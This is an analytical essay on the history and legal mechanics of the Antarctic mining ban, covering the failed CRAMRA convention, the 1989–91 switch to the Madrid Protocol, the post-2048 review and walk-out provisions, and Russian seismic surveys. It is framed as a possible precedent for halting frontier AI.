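# The 1991 Antarctic mining ban as a precedent for an indefinite halt to frontier AI

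## The Antarctic Treaty and the 1988 plan to regulate mining

The Antarctic mining ban prohibits all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. It is part of the Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement that the states governing Antarctica adopted in 1991. Three years earlier, the same states had agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under licence. A few participants in debates about artificial intelligence have mentioned the ban as a precedent for halting work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) or on superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks).

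Such a halt could be a moratorium or an indefinite ban. A moratorium suspends an activity for a set time or until a stated condition is met. An indefinite ban has no end date, though it may include a procedure for lifting it. Antarctica had a moratorium on mining, then a detailed plan to regulate it, and then an indefinite ban.

### The 1959 Treaty

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, soon after their scientists had worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Seven of the twelve claimed territory there: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap, and no state without a claim has recognised any of the seven. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later.

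Article IV of the Treaty sets this dispute aside without settling it. Claimant states keep their claims, but no other state has to accept them. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the Treaty is in force counts for or against a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The Treaty also prohibits military bases, weapons tests and the dumping of radioactive waste. Under Article VII, the voting states, called Consultative Parties, may send observers to inspect any station or installation, and may also inspect from the air. The Consultative Parties are the original twelve members and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, and they numbered 22 by 1989. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1989), in *Summary, Issues, and Options*, credited the arrangement with keeping the continent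 demilitarised for nearly thirty years. OTA advised the US Congress, which had to consider whether the country should join the new minerals convention.

### A gap in the Treaty, and a temporary restraint

The Treaty has no rule on mining. Its negotiators raised the subject in 1959 but concluded that it would be premature to cover it, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the handbook of Antarctic Treaty documents. The subject was also awkward for them because a rule about who may mine comes close to a rule about who owns the land, a question Article IV was written to avoid.

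By 1970, companies had reopened the question of Antarctic mining by asking several governments about prospecting for oil offshore. The 1973 rise in oil prices and scientific drilling in the Ross Sea increased their interest. The governments feared that the Treaty system might collapse if any of them let its own firms go ahead. They asked the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research for advice, and its specialists concluded, in effect, that the risks were great but did not rule out mining from the start.

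In 1977 the Consultative Parties agreed to "urge their nationals and other States to refrain from all exploration and exploitation" while they made progress towards agreed rules. This moratorium was fairly soft, since it was voluntary and depended on progress in the talks. It also left room for doubt about compliance. Geologists doing basic research use much the same survey methods as prospectors, and in practice the difference was that researchers had to give notice and make their results freely available. *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, OTA's chapter on the new agreement, noted that some data from past "research" surveys was still unpublished, which led to speculation about the surveys' purpose.

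The parties decided in 1981 to negotiate a minerals regime. Christopher Beeby of New Zealand chaired the talks, which took twelve sessions between June 1982 and June 1988. Outside pressure helped, because some members of the United Nations were questioning whether so small a group of states should run a continent, and the group wanted to show that it could deal with the problem itself. On 2 June 1988 the twenty states that were then Consultative Parties adopted the convention by consensus. The Final Act of the meeting extended the restraint to prospecting until the convention took effect.

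### What there was to mine

OTA reported no known mineral deposits of commercial interest in Antarctica. Geologists had found small traces of many minerals, but the only substantial accumulations were of coal and iron ore, which were too cheap and plentiful elsewhere to be worth shipping from Antarctica. Ice covers about 98 percent of the continent. Past estimates of its oil rested on "virtually no data", and improving them would require seismic surveys and exploratory drilling in the offshore basins.

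OTA also modelled the economics of an oil field, using assumptions it called very favourable. Only a giant field, with at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil, seemed likely ever to be profitable, and even a very large one would need world oil prices to at least double. The office did not expect any oil production for thirty years, "if ever". Among metals, it thought a rich, accessible gold deposit on the Antarctic Peninsula would be the most likely to be mined. It did not think technology was the main obstacle, because the oil industry was already learning to work in deep water and among icebergs elsewhere.

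The states were bargaining over mineral wealth that might not exist, which probably made agreement easier. They believed they had to settle the rules before anyone found any, because afterwards the claimant states would have far more to lose by compromising.

### How the minerals convention would have worked

The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (CRAMRA) prohibits any mineral activity outside its rules and requires a permit to explore or develop a deposit. OTA pointed out that the Antarctic fisheries convention takes the opposite approach, allowing fishing unless a specific measure forbids it.

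Two bodies would have made the decisions. The Commission would have included every state that was a Consultative Party when the convention opened for signature, plus other states doing relevant research or sponsoring a project. For each area the Commission opened, a Regulatory Committee of ten states, four claimants and six non-claimants, would have handled permits. A scientific advisory committee and a meeting of all parties would have given advice but had no vote. The table assumes that the committee has ten members and all of them vote.

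| Step | Who decides | Vote needed | Fewest states that could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | The sponsoring state, after notifying the Commission | None | None could simply veto it |
| Opening an area | Commission | Consensus | One |
| Guidelines for the area | Regulatory Committee | Two-thirds, with at least half of each group | Three claimants, or any four members |
| Exploration permit and contract | Regulatory Committee | Two-thirds, with a majority of each group | Two claimants, or three non-claimants |
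| Development permit | Regulatory Committee | Same majority for changes to the contract; otherwise unclear | Disputed |

Suppose a Japanese oil company suspected there was a giant oil field under the Ross Sea, in the sector New Zealand claims. To pursue the field, the company would need Japan to sponsor it, vouch for its finances and competence, and bear part of the liability for any damage that proper supervision would have prevented.

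Prospecting would be the easiest stage. Japan would notify the Commission nine months ahead and attach an environmental assessment. The company could then run seismic surveys, collect samples and drill up to 25 metres deep. A worried government could ask Japan for an explanation and, with five others, call a meeting of the Commission. A three-quarters majority there could restrict or prohibit prospecting. The company could keep commercially valuable data private for ten years, or longer if Japan certified that the data still had commercial value. But prospecting would give the company no right to the oil, and a rival could later apply for the same block.

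To go further, Japan would have to ask the Commission to open the area, and here one formal objection would end the matter. The members were supposed to judge whether opening the area was consistent with the convention, above all with the environmental tests in Article 4. These require enough information for an informed judgment. They also require a finding that the activity would not cause:

- significant harm to air or water quality, or significant changes to the land, sea or atmosphere
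- significant changes in animal or plant populations, or further danger to threatened species
- damage or substantial risk to places of special scientific, historic or wilderness value
- significant effects on regional or global climate.

Safe technology must also exist, as must the capacity to monitor the effects and respond to accidents. The imagined project would have struggled to meet the requirement on accidents in 1989, when OTA judged the Treaty states not "adequately prepared to contain and clean up offshore oil spills" in Antarctica. However, the convention did not define "significant" or "adequate", and a tribunal could not substitute its own judgment for the Commission's. A state could therefore present almost any objection as an environmental one, or trade its consent for a share in the venture, and OTA expected some bargaining of this sort.

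Even if every member agreed, Article 8 barred any application for an exploration permit until a separate protocol on liability was in force for the sponsoring state. The Commission's members had to adopt that protocol by consensus, and it then needed the same ratifications as the convention. The Commission also had to set general rules on suspending and cancelling contracts, and inspection arrangements had to be in place before any exploration began.

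The Regulatory Committee would act next. New Zealand, as the claimant, would have a guaranteed seat, as would the United States and the Soviet Union. New Zealand would also nominate the other three claimants, and at least three members would have to be developing countries. The committee would divide the area into blocks, write guidelines and negotiate a contract, called a Management Scheme in CRAMRA, covering matters from safety standards to payments resembling taxes. At least seven states would have to approve the contract, including three claimants and four non-claimants. Approval would give the company an exploration permit and the exclusive right to develop what it found, subject to one more review.

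The terms of that review were unclear. Before production the company would need a development permit, and Article 54 required the committee to consider whether changed plans or newly foreseen environmental effects called for changes to the contract. It did not specify what would happen if the committee could not agree on the changes. OTA reported that investors read the article as a procedure for amending the contract, with the permit issued automatically if no amendment won enough votes. They argued that nobody would pay for exploration in Antarctica if two or three states could then make the spending worthless. Environmental groups wanted the committee to decide again whether the project should proceed, because full production could do far more harm than exploration. OTA thought the ambiguity mattered less than it seemed, since only unforeseen environmental effects would still be open at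 that stage, and it advised the US Senate to attach its own interpretation. Even after production began, the committee would have to suspend operations whose effects exceeded what it had judged acceptable.

According to OTA, no earlier Antarctic agreement had given the claimants any special right as claimants. CRAMRA gave them guaranteed seats, a separate voting group and a part in drafting contracts for the areas they claimed. In exchange they would give up the hope of exclusive rights to the minerals there, so a claimant government could fairly describe the deal at home as either recognition or surrender. The claimants had also wanted a guaranteed share of surplus revenue, but got only a vague promise to respect the interests of the states most directly concerned.

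### A barrier or a door

OTA saw the convention mainly as a barrier to mining. It would keep each area closed until every member of the Commission agreed to open it. Without the convention, OTA thought, a major find might set off an unregulated "gold rush", in which claimants revived dormant claims, other states ignored them, and the Treaty system broke down. It concluded that the text leaned towards restricting development and that ratification would serve American interests. Oil and mining companies gave the convention lukewarm support, because they disliked having to satisfy so many governments but preferred these rules to none.

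Environmental groups feared that CRAMRA would open Antarctica to mining. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, which represented many of them, objected that the small Regulatory Committees could make deals that the Commission had no power to overturn. In May 1989 the coalition called for a conservation convention to replace CRAMRA. The broader worry was that licensing an activity makes it legitimate and gives investors the certainty they lack.

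OTA's findings give this worry considerable support. The office wrote that American companies would have no interest in Antarctic minerals without an established legal regime, that a major discovery might be less likely if the convention never took effect, and that ratification would probably bring some prospecting fairly soon. It also doubted that a veto would survive serious pressure. If Western countries badly needed oil, they could threaten to leave the convention, which any party could do on two years' notice, and the other members would be alarmed enough to give way.

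The two camps were largely comparing CRAMRA with different alternatives. It was strict compared with having no rules, but permissive compared with a ban. OTA considered a ban and wrote that it had "no chance of success" unless every state that wanted to keep access to the minerals changed its policy. Those states adopted a ban within about two years.

The entry-into-force rule made such a reversal possible. Article 62 required ratification by 16 of the 20 Consultative Parties that had taken part in the final session, 11 of them developed countries and 5 developing. The 16 also had to include every state needed to set up the convention's institutions in every part of Antarctica. Each Regulatory Committee had to include the claimants to its area and the two superpowers, so all seven claimants, the United States and the Soviet Union had to join, as the Final Act confirmed. Any one of these nine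 states could therefore keep the convention from taking effect by refusing to join, and in 1989 two of the claimants, Australia and France, did so.

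## Why the treaty parties switched from regulation to prohibition

Australia and France both helped negotiate the Antarctic minerals convention (CRAMRA) that they later rejected. Rothwell (1990), in *The Antarctic Treaty System*, found no serious dissent about the need for a minerals regime during the six years of talks. Serious opposition emerged after the Wellington meeting adopted CRAMRA in June 1988, when each government had to decide at home whether to join. One claimant's refusal could block the convention but could not produce a ban, because a ban also needed consensus and several powerful states opposed one. The failure of CRAMRA and the agreement to prohibit mining therefore need separate explanations.

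### The reversal, 1988 to 1991

CRAMRA opened for signature on 25 November 1988. Four days earlier, the *Sydney Morning Herald* had revealed a confidential letter in which Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, warned fellow ministers against signing. In France, the opposition started outside the government. Jacques Cousteau, the undersea explorer and film-maker, read about the convention in a newspaper in 1988 and began to campaign against it. According to the journalist Christopher Dickey, the French government fully supported CRAMRA then, but polls had for years ranked Cousteau the most popular man in the country.

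Two shipping accidents followed in early 1989. In January the *Bahía Paraíso*, an Argentine navy ship carrying supplies and tourists, struck rocks near an American research station on the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked diesel fuel. In March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about eleven million gallons of crude oil.

On 20 April 1989 the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, publicly questioned the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA). In Australia the opposition called for a mining ban in early May, and the Senate opposed CRAMRA. Prime Minister Bob Hawke's foreign and environment departments had advised in favour of it, but he overruled them and announced on 22 May that Australia would not sign. Australia would instead work within the Antarctic Treaty system for a new environmental convention that banned mining.

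New Zealand, whose diplomat had chaired the minerals talks, was "appalled", according to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*. Peter Wilkniss, who ran polar programmes at the US National Science Foundation, told a New Zealand newspaper that the opposition was "very unexpected". He thought the minerals convention (CRAMRA) had satisfactory safeguards and said that New Zealand and the United States had negotiated it in good faith (Malthus, 1989, *Ice convention 'closes a gap'*). American officials also warned that if the convention failed, the United States would no longer feel bound by the voluntary restraint on mining. Hawke toured foreign capitals in June to win support, but only the French government fully supported him.

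On 18 August Hawke and Rocard made the proposal a joint one. Both leaders considered mining incompatible with protecting the Antarctic environment, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. But in the paper they took to the Consultative Meeting in Paris that October, they did not expressly demand a mining ban. They proposed that the parties regulate human activities or, "where agreed as necessary", prohibit them. The parties put off the choice and scheduled one special meeting for 1990 on comprehensive environmental protection, and another on the liability rules that CRAMRA needed before anyone could explore for minerals. Five months after Hawke's announcement, they were therefore working on both the convention and its possible replacement.

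In February 1990 New Zealand's new prime minister, Geoffrey Palmer, set aside ratification of CRAMRA. A special meeting on environmental protection opened in Viña del Mar, Chile, that November and ended in December without agreement. But by then only Japan still supported CRAMRA in its original form (Deihl, *Antarctica*, 1991). Negotiators finished the agreement in Madrid, in sessions in April, June and October 1991. The United States withheld its support in June, but President George H. W. Bush announced on 3 July that it would sign. The parties adopted the Madrid Protocol on 4 October 1991, and every Consultative Party signed it within a year.

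Historians and lawyers disagree about why the treaty parties switched from regulation to prohibition. The ranking below puts the most important causes first and is a judgement based on the evidence that follows it.

| Cause | Part in the death of CRAMRA | Part in the agreement on a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental campaigns and party politics | Main motive in Australia, and important in France | Large, especially in the US Congress |
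| One claimant's power to stop CRAMRA | Made that motive decisive | Indirect, by removing the alternative |
| No working mine or industry to defend | Small | Large, because a ban cost little |
| Australian economic and sovereignty interests | Substantial, especially early on | Small |
| The concession on exit to the United States | None | Secured the American signature |
| Oil spills | Affected the timing | Small |
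| Criticism at the United Nations | Slight | Slight |

### What killed the convention

Hawke's announcement was enough to stop CRAMRA, although Rothwell saw two ways it might have survived, neither of which happened. Australia and France had said only that they would not sign, so they could still have joined later by another route. Some lawyers also argued that a determined group of states could try to bring the convention into force without them.

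Australia's veto allowed it to stop CRAMRA but doesn't explain why it wanted to. Nine states had this veto, including the two superpowers, and seven of them signed the convention.

Electoral politics is the best-supported motive for Australia's change of position. By the time Hawke's cabinet met, the opposition had already taken the greener position, many of the government's own members of parliament wanted a ban, and five green candidates had just won seats in Tasmania's state election. If the government had signed, it would have had to defend a mining treaty against most of the voters it needed. Wilkniss, who had no stake in Australian politics, also attributed the change to the rise of parties with environmental platforms in Australia and Europe, along with the two spills. Rothwell reported that the sudden reversal made some governments suspicious of Australian and French motives, and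 asked whether the power of green parties was behind it.

Darby (1994), in *Non-state actors in the Antarctic treaty system*, argues that environmental organisations were chiefly responsible for CRAMRA's defeat. On this account, the Treaty states had negotiated in private, few people knew about the negotiations, and the convention had no legitimacy when it reached the public. Shortis (2015), in *Who can resist this guy?*, credits Cousteau in particular with a "pivotal role".

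The campaigns' earlier record makes the claim harder to accept in full. An international parks conference called for an Antarctic "world park" as early as 1972. New Zealand took the idea to the Consultative Parties in 1975, but only Chile supported it and it never reached the formal agenda. Environmental groups followed the minerals talks through the 1980s but could not prevent the adoption of CRAMRA. Their arguments had changed little by 1989, but the decision had moved from a closed meeting of diplomats, where campaigners had little influence, to prime ministers, whom they could influence a good deal because prime ministers had to face voters. Darby's account is therefore convincing for Australia and France, though it depends on a veto that the campaigners had done nothing to create.

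Keating's case against CRAMRA was mostly about money. According to the leaked letter, quoted in Abdel-Motaal's *Averting the Battle for Antarctica*, signing "would concede our economic claims over Antarctica for virtually nothing". Australia, which claims 42 percent of the continent, had sought automatic royalties and taxes from mining but failed to get them. Keating also objected to a loophole that might let the superpowers subsidise unprofitable Antarctic mines for strategic reasons, leaving Australian mining companies with no remedy if this harmed them. The international lawyer William Bush, endorsing Jackson's insider history *Who Saved Antarctica?*, describes a meeting of interests between environmentalists and "a mining industry out to protect its patch". *Australia and the Convention for the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (Blay and Tsamenyi, 1990) also considers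 both economic and environmental reasons for the reversal.

These interests best explain the early resistance inside the Australian government, since Keating wrote before either spill and before the parliamentary opposition changed its policy. They explain less well why Australia asked for a ban, because a government that mainly wanted royalties could have tried to reopen the terms. Still, a ban suited Australia's claim fairly well. If nobody mined, no foreign company would take minerals from land that Australia considered its own, and Australia would not have to give up its demand for revenue. Ministers who cared little about wilderness could support the policy for that reason, and by May 1989 Keating was publicly backing a world park.

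France had its own reasons to want a new Antarctic policy. French politicians had spent much of the 1970s and 1980s debating whether to keep the country's Antarctic territory at all, and building an airstrip there had damaged the local environment. In *A Few Acres of Ice*, Martin-Nielsen (2023) argues that environmental leadership gave France a new justification for its claim and a stronger voice among the Treaty states, and concludes that political calculation mattered as much as concern for nature. This fits how quickly France went from full support for CRAMRA in 1988 to open doubt the following April, but Cousteau's popularity would also explain the speed, and the two motives are hard to separate.

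The oil spills do not seem to have moved any government that lacked another reason to move, though their timing makes their influence easy to overrate. They gave campaigners a vivid example of what oil could do in cold water, and they probably made it easier for politicians to change sides in the spring of 1989. However, Keating and Cousteau had both turned against CRAMRA before either ship ran aground. Argentina, which owned the *Bahía Paraíso*, signed the convention within about two months of losing it, and the American government kept supporting CRAMRA after the far larger spill in Alaska. Neither accident involved Antarctic mining, and a ban on mining would not have prevented the one that happened in Antarctica.

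Criticism at the United Nations had been building since 1982, when Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, told the General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. The Assembly later passed repeated resolutions calling for a halt to the minerals talks until all states could take part. Abdel-Motaal treats this as perhaps the most serious objection to CRAMRA. Rothwell's evidence suggests otherwise. The Treaty states made a few small concessions to developing countries in the text, and the criticism had probably drawn the Treaty states closer together. A ban agreed among the same small group also would not have met the critics' demand that the continent's mineral wealth benefit all states.

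### Why the parties then agreed on a ban

The convention's defenders thought Australia and France were taking a serious risk. According to Deihl, they feared the same unregulated gold rush that OTA did. Rothwell pointed out in early 1990 that mining was now unregulated apart from the 1977 moratorium. From 1991, any Consultative Party could also call a conference to review the whole Antarctic Treaty, and Rothwell thought the dispute might conceivably break up the treaty system.

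This fear was reasonable, because Australia had blocked a strict set of controls without a replacement ready, and the other states could block Australia's proposal just as easily. But the restraint held. No state opened a mine, nobody called the review conference, and the parties agreed on the Protocol a little over two years after Hawke's announcement. It did not enter into force until January 1998, and no mining began in those years either.

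The fear of having no rules probably helped the ban. Once it was clear that Australia and France would not give way, the United States, Britain and Japan could no longer get CRAMRA. They could accept a prohibition or rely on voluntary restraint, which they had called inadequate. Governments that had warned that a lack of rules might wreck the Treaty system had good reason to accept the only binding rules available. This is an inference from the governments' situation, but it fits New Zealand well. New Zealand had put more work into CRAMRA than anyone, and it had a territorial claim and a strong interest in keeping the Treaty system together. It dropped the convention within nine months, which Rothwell saw as a sign that international support for CRAMRA was fading. New Zealand also faced domestic pressure from an active environmental movement.

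A ban was also much simpler to negotiate. CRAMRA had taken six years because the parties had to divide power over permits, contracts and revenue between claimants and everyone else. A ban required no such division, and the Protocol took just under a year to negotiate, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. The ban also left the territorial claims unchanged, unlike New Zealand's 1975 proposal, under which an international administration might have taken over the continent.

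Prohibition was easier to accept because no one had much to lose. No company held a permit or had a mine in Antarctica, and no workforce depended on one. Wilkniss expected no mining for twenty or even fifty years, with or without CRAMRA. Deihl described some of the engineering problems. In the Arctic's Beaufort Sea, companies drilled from artificial gravel islands in shallow water, but Antarctic waters are on average ten to twenty times deeper. Antarctic icebergs scrape the seabed, so operators would have to bury pipelines and wellheads below the reach of the ice. The whole production system would have to run underwater for nine months of the year without maintenance from the surface.

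All of this explains why the states gave up so little by changing their minds, but not why they changed them, because it was just as true in 1988, when they chose regulation. It is hard to imagine the United States or Japan agreeing to close a productive oil field on similar terms. The states did still give up something. Deihl cites an American estimate of fifteen billion barrels of recoverable oil in the Ross Sea, although the figure rested on very little data. He also reports that a Japanese government agency had been exploring for minerals in the seas around Antarctica. That interest may be why Japan defended CRAMRA the longest. Japan joined the consensus during the Madrid sessions, most likely because it was isolated.

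In the United States the change came through Congress, where Senator Al Gore was among those pressing for full protection of the continent. In November 1990 President Bush signed the Antarctic Protection Act and a joint resolution urging immediate negotiations towards such protection. The Act made it illegal for Americans, or anyone else under US jurisdiction, to prospect for, explore or develop Antarctic minerals. It also urged other countries to join in negotiating an indefinite ban. Because the United States had stopped its own companies from mining there before the Madrid sessions began, it had less reason to hold out for a convention whose main purpose was to license them.

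The administration still would not accept a ban that other states could keep in place forever against American wishes, and this objection delayed agreement in June 1991. The other parties conceded a walk-out clause, which gives a state a limited right to withdraw from the Protocol if an agreed amendment fails to take effect. Bush then announced that the United States would sign. The timing is good evidence that the concession secured the American signature. The concession played no part in the abandonment of CRAMRA, and it does not explain why the United States was willing to discuss a ban, which Congress had largely settled the year before.

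Britain changed its position in a similar but less clear-cut way. Parliament passed a law in July 1989 so that the government could ratify CRAMRA, but the opposition no longer supported the policy, and John Major later intervened in favour of a ban.

Elliott argues more broadly in *The politics of the Antarctic* that the Treaty states came to rank environmental protection higher against security and sovereignty, and that environmental organisations did much to bring this about. Some such change must have happened, because so many governments changed position within two years while learning almost nothing new about the minerals. But the change in values seems to have been narrower than Elliott's account implies. Australia and France defended their territorial claims throughout, and the United States insisted on a way out of the ban. The ban won consensus partly because it let states keep both.

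## How the ban can end, and whether it has been tested

### What Article 7 prohibits

The ban is a single sentence in Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol (formally the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991): "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban applies south of 60° south, and no state may join the Protocol with a reservation. The Protocol became binding on 14 January 1998, after all 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 had ratified it.

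The Protocol's obligations are much firmer than the voluntary restraint of 1977. Each party must take legal measures to enforce the ban, report on them every year, and alert the others to any activity that affects the Protocol's aims. The Treaty's inspections also apply, and observers may see the records that the Protocol requires. If two parties dispute whether an activity breaks Article 7, and a year of talks does not settle it, either can take the other to an arbitral tribunal, or to the International Court of Justice if both have chosen that court. Neither body may rule on territorial claims.

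The ban's weak point is its exemption for scientific research. The Protocol defines neither "scientific research" nor "mineral resource activities", as the Wilson Center, an American research institute, points out. The abandoned minerals convention (CRAMRA) did define prospecting, as work to find areas of mineral potential for possible exploration and development. In a 2022 paper for GIGA, a German research institute, Patrick Flamm and Alan Hemmings assume that this definition still applies. That assumption is reasonable, but a government could dispute it because CRAMRA never entered into force. The definition also depends on the purpose of the work, which is hard for outsiders to observe because prospecting and scientific research use much the same methods.

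### The lawful ways out

Under Article 25(1) of the Protocol, the parties can amend it at any time if every Consultative Party agrees and ratifies the change. There are now 29 Consultative Parties, and until 2048 any one of them can keep the ban in place.

Paragraph 2 adds a second route. From 14 January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, any Consultative Party may request a review conference. The parties have to hold one only if it is requested, and must then do so as soon as practicable.

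The conference can adopt an amendment without unanimity. Paragraph 3 requires a majority of all parties to the Protocol, including three quarters of the 26 original Consultative Parties, which means at least 20 of them.

Paragraph 4 sets a much higher bar for the amendment to take effect. Three quarters of the Consultative Parties at that time must ratify it, including all 26 original ones. With 29 Consultative Parties, the three-quarters requirement adds nothing, because 26 is already about nine tenths of the total. It would matter only if the number of Consultative Parties reached 35.

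Paragraph 5(a) keeps the mining ban in place unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Any amendment to Article 7 proposed at a review conference must include such a regime. The regime must also safeguard the interests of every state covered by Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, whether or not that state claims territory or recognises claims. To lift the ban, the parties would therefore have to negotiate something like CRAMRA again, including the bargain over ownership that made CRAMRA so complicated.

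Paragraph 5(b) is the walk-out clause that the United States demanded in 1991. If an amendment to the mining ban has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice of withdrawal from the Protocol, and the withdrawal takes effect two years later.

| Step | Earliest date | What it requires | Fewest states that could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment by unanimity | Any time | Agreement and ratification by all Consultative Parties | One |
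| Adoption at a review conference | January 2048 | A majority of parties, including 20 of the original 26 | Seven of the original 26 |
| Entry into force of that amendment | After adoption | Ratification by three quarters of Consultative Parties, including all the original 26 | One of the original 26 |
| Withdrawal by a single state | Notice in January 2051, departure in January 2053 | An adopted amendment that has stalled for three years | None |

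The 2053 date assumes that a conference meets and adopts an amendment in January 2048, which is very unlikely. CRAMRA took six years to negotiate. If talks on a new mining regime began in 2048 and took as long, the parties would adopt it in 2054, a state could give notice in 2057, and it could leave in 2059. States could shorten this by negotiating before 2048 or starting from the text of CRAMRA.

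An original party can stop a mining amendment from taking effect by refusing to ratify it. The ban would then formally remain, but after three years the walk-out clause would let any other party leave, including those that want to mine. Opponents of mining would be safer blocking the amendment at the conference, which would take seven of the original 26 states.

Two governments that had helped to adopt CRAMRA later refused to join it. If two governments did the same after 2048 with an amendment permitting mining, their refusals would allow countries to withdraw from the ban. This is plausible because diplomats vote at the conference, but parliaments often have to approve ratification, years later and under different political pressures.

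### The 2048 misconception

Neither the mining ban nor the Antarctic Treaty has an expiry date, though many people believe that one or both expire in 2048. In 2016 the Consultative Parties unanimously adopted a resolution reaffirming the ban. According to MercoPress (2016), a South Atlantic news agency, the United States had proposed it for the Protocol's 25th anniversary, partly in reply to press reports of an expiry. The belief persisted, and in Helsinki in 2023 the parties adopted another resolution, which asked governments to "commit to dispelling the myth" (Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, *Final Report*, 2023). Nor will a review take place automatically in 2048, a related misconception that the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) corrects.

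People who agree that the ban has no expiry date still disagree about how secure it is. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), which campaigned against CRAMRA, considers it very secure. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024) cites the 26 ratifications and the requirement for a mining regime, but omits the walk-out clause. It also argues that a major change is unlikely because the Treaty states find it so hard to reach consensus.

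The South African news outlet Daily Maverick, which has done much of the reporting on Russian activity in Antarctica, emphasizes that the ban can end. Its article *Antarctica Day 2024* (2024) calls the claim that only consensus and a mining agreement could lift the ban after 2048 "a dangerous half-truth". It says the ban "does not expire" but "is not immune to expiry".

The coalition is right that lifting the ban for everyone would require something very close to consensus. The vote at the conference needs only a majority, but any one of 26 states could still prevent the change. The coalition's argument from deadlock is much weaker after 2048, though. Until then, disagreement among the parties keeps the ban in place, but afterwards a disagreement over ratification would let states leave. Daily Maverick is right about this, although "walk out" makes the exit sound easier than it is. No state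 can leave this way until at least twenty of the original Consultative Parties have voted for rules that would permit mining. If that many governments wanted mining, the ban would be at serious risk even without the exit clause.

A state that left would still face the problems that existed before the ban. It would presumably remain a party to the Antarctic Treaty, so it could not base a territorial claim on a mine, and claimant states would contest its right to the minerals. Flamm and Hemmings think the whole treaty system might collapse after a state left, and that the likelihood of a departure would depend on which state wanted to leave.

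Their main concern is that the review date, which they call a "twinkling green light", gives governments a reason to prepare now for mining that they think may become possible after 2048. They propose that the Consultative Parties adopt a binding measure never to begin extracting oil or gas in Antarctica, leaving other minerals under the existing ban. "Never" is a little strong, since the parties could presumably repeal the measure by a later consensus. The measure would still strengthen the ban on oil and gas, because a state that left the Protocol would probably remain bound by a measure adopted under the Treaty itself. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that the coalition submitted a shortened version of the paper to the 2022 treaty meeting in Berlin but did not introduce it, so the delegates never discussed it.

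### The Russian surveys

No state has mined in Antarctica since the ban took effect. It is less clear whether every state has refrained from prospecting, mainly because of one Russian ship.

The *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* belongs to Rosgeo, Russia's state-owned mineral exploration company, and has sailed to Antarctica through Cape Town for much of the time since 1998. It tows airguns that use sound waves to map the rock layers under the seabed, and its surveys span about 4.5 million square kilometres of ocean. In February 2020 Rosgeo announced from Cape Town that the sedimentary basins off East Antarctica might hold 70 billion tons of hydrocarbons, or about 500 billion barrels. That would cover more than a decade of world oil consumption, but the estimate is based on seismic data, and nobody has drilled to check it. Some later news reports placed huge reserves in the Weddell Sea, on the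 other side of the continent. The ship surveyed there six times between 2011 and 2022, which suggests strong interest but does not show that there is any oil.

The best evidence that this is prospecting comes from Rosgeo's subsidiary, the Polar Marine Geosurvey Expedition. Walters (2025), in *Westminster moves to counter Russian ‘mining’ in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe*, quotes the expedition's 2017 report, which described the work as "of a geopolitical nature" and as guaranteeing Russia's full participation in any future development of Antarctic minerals. The expedition's 2022 report cited a government decree under which the research aims include building an information base for forecasting the continent's "mineral resource potential". Both passages match CRAMRA's definition of prospecting fairly closely. Hemmings, who was in New Zealand's delegation to the talks in Viña del Mar,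 told Walters that Russia was engaged in "what is manifestly mineral prospecting".

Rosgeo maintains that the surveys are scientific research, which the Protocol allows. Russia gave the other parties a similar assurance in a paper at their 2002 meeting, and a draft of that paper placed any use of Antarctic minerals in the "indefinitely remote future". A 2025 study led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute did use the ship's measurements from 1994, among others, to help explain how the southern Kerguelen Plateau formed. South Africa, which is also a party to the Protocol, accepts the Russian account and lets the ship use its port. In May 2024 Jane Rumble, the head of polar affairs at Britain's Foreign Office, told a parliamentary inquiry that there was no evidence of a breach of the treaty. The inquiry nevertheless concluded that the nature and intent of the surveys "cast doubt on compliance"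 and called for Russia to disclose all the data.

Disclosure has traditionally separated research from prospecting in Antarctica, and it is probably the most useful test available. The Polar Marine Geosurvey Expedition stopped posting regular reports after protests in Cape Town drew attention to them. That is a bad sign, though a company might also do this to avoid publicity. On present evidence, Russia appears to be collecting information partly for its commercial value while staying within a loose reading of the exemption for science. The same work could be lawful or unlawful depending on how a tribunal interpreted that exemption, and no government appears to have asked one to rule on it.

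The United States has responded indirectly. In February 2024 it sanctioned the ship, and it told Daily Maverick that the purpose was to constrain future Russian "energy and mining projects abroad". That is not a finding about the Protocol, so Walters reads too much into the sanctions in regarding them as the first recognition by a state that the surveys are more than science.

### Reaffirmations and recent pressure

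Russia joined the consensus for both resolutions reaffirming the ban. In 2023 three quarters of the Consultative Parties co-sponsored the American proposal, a level of support the US embassy called a record. The parties also confirmed in a separate climate declaration that the ban covers fossil fuels. But according to Daily Maverick, the American working paper did not mention the Russian surveys. The outlet found no record that delegates discussed them at the meeting.

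The resolutions are therefore weak evidence of restraint. A government gives up nothing by reaffirming a ban on an activity it has no near-term plan to begin, and Russia did so while continuing its surveys. The resolutions still have some value, because they show that no government wants to be seen opposing the ban, and a state planning to mine would have to abandon a position it had repeatedly endorsed.

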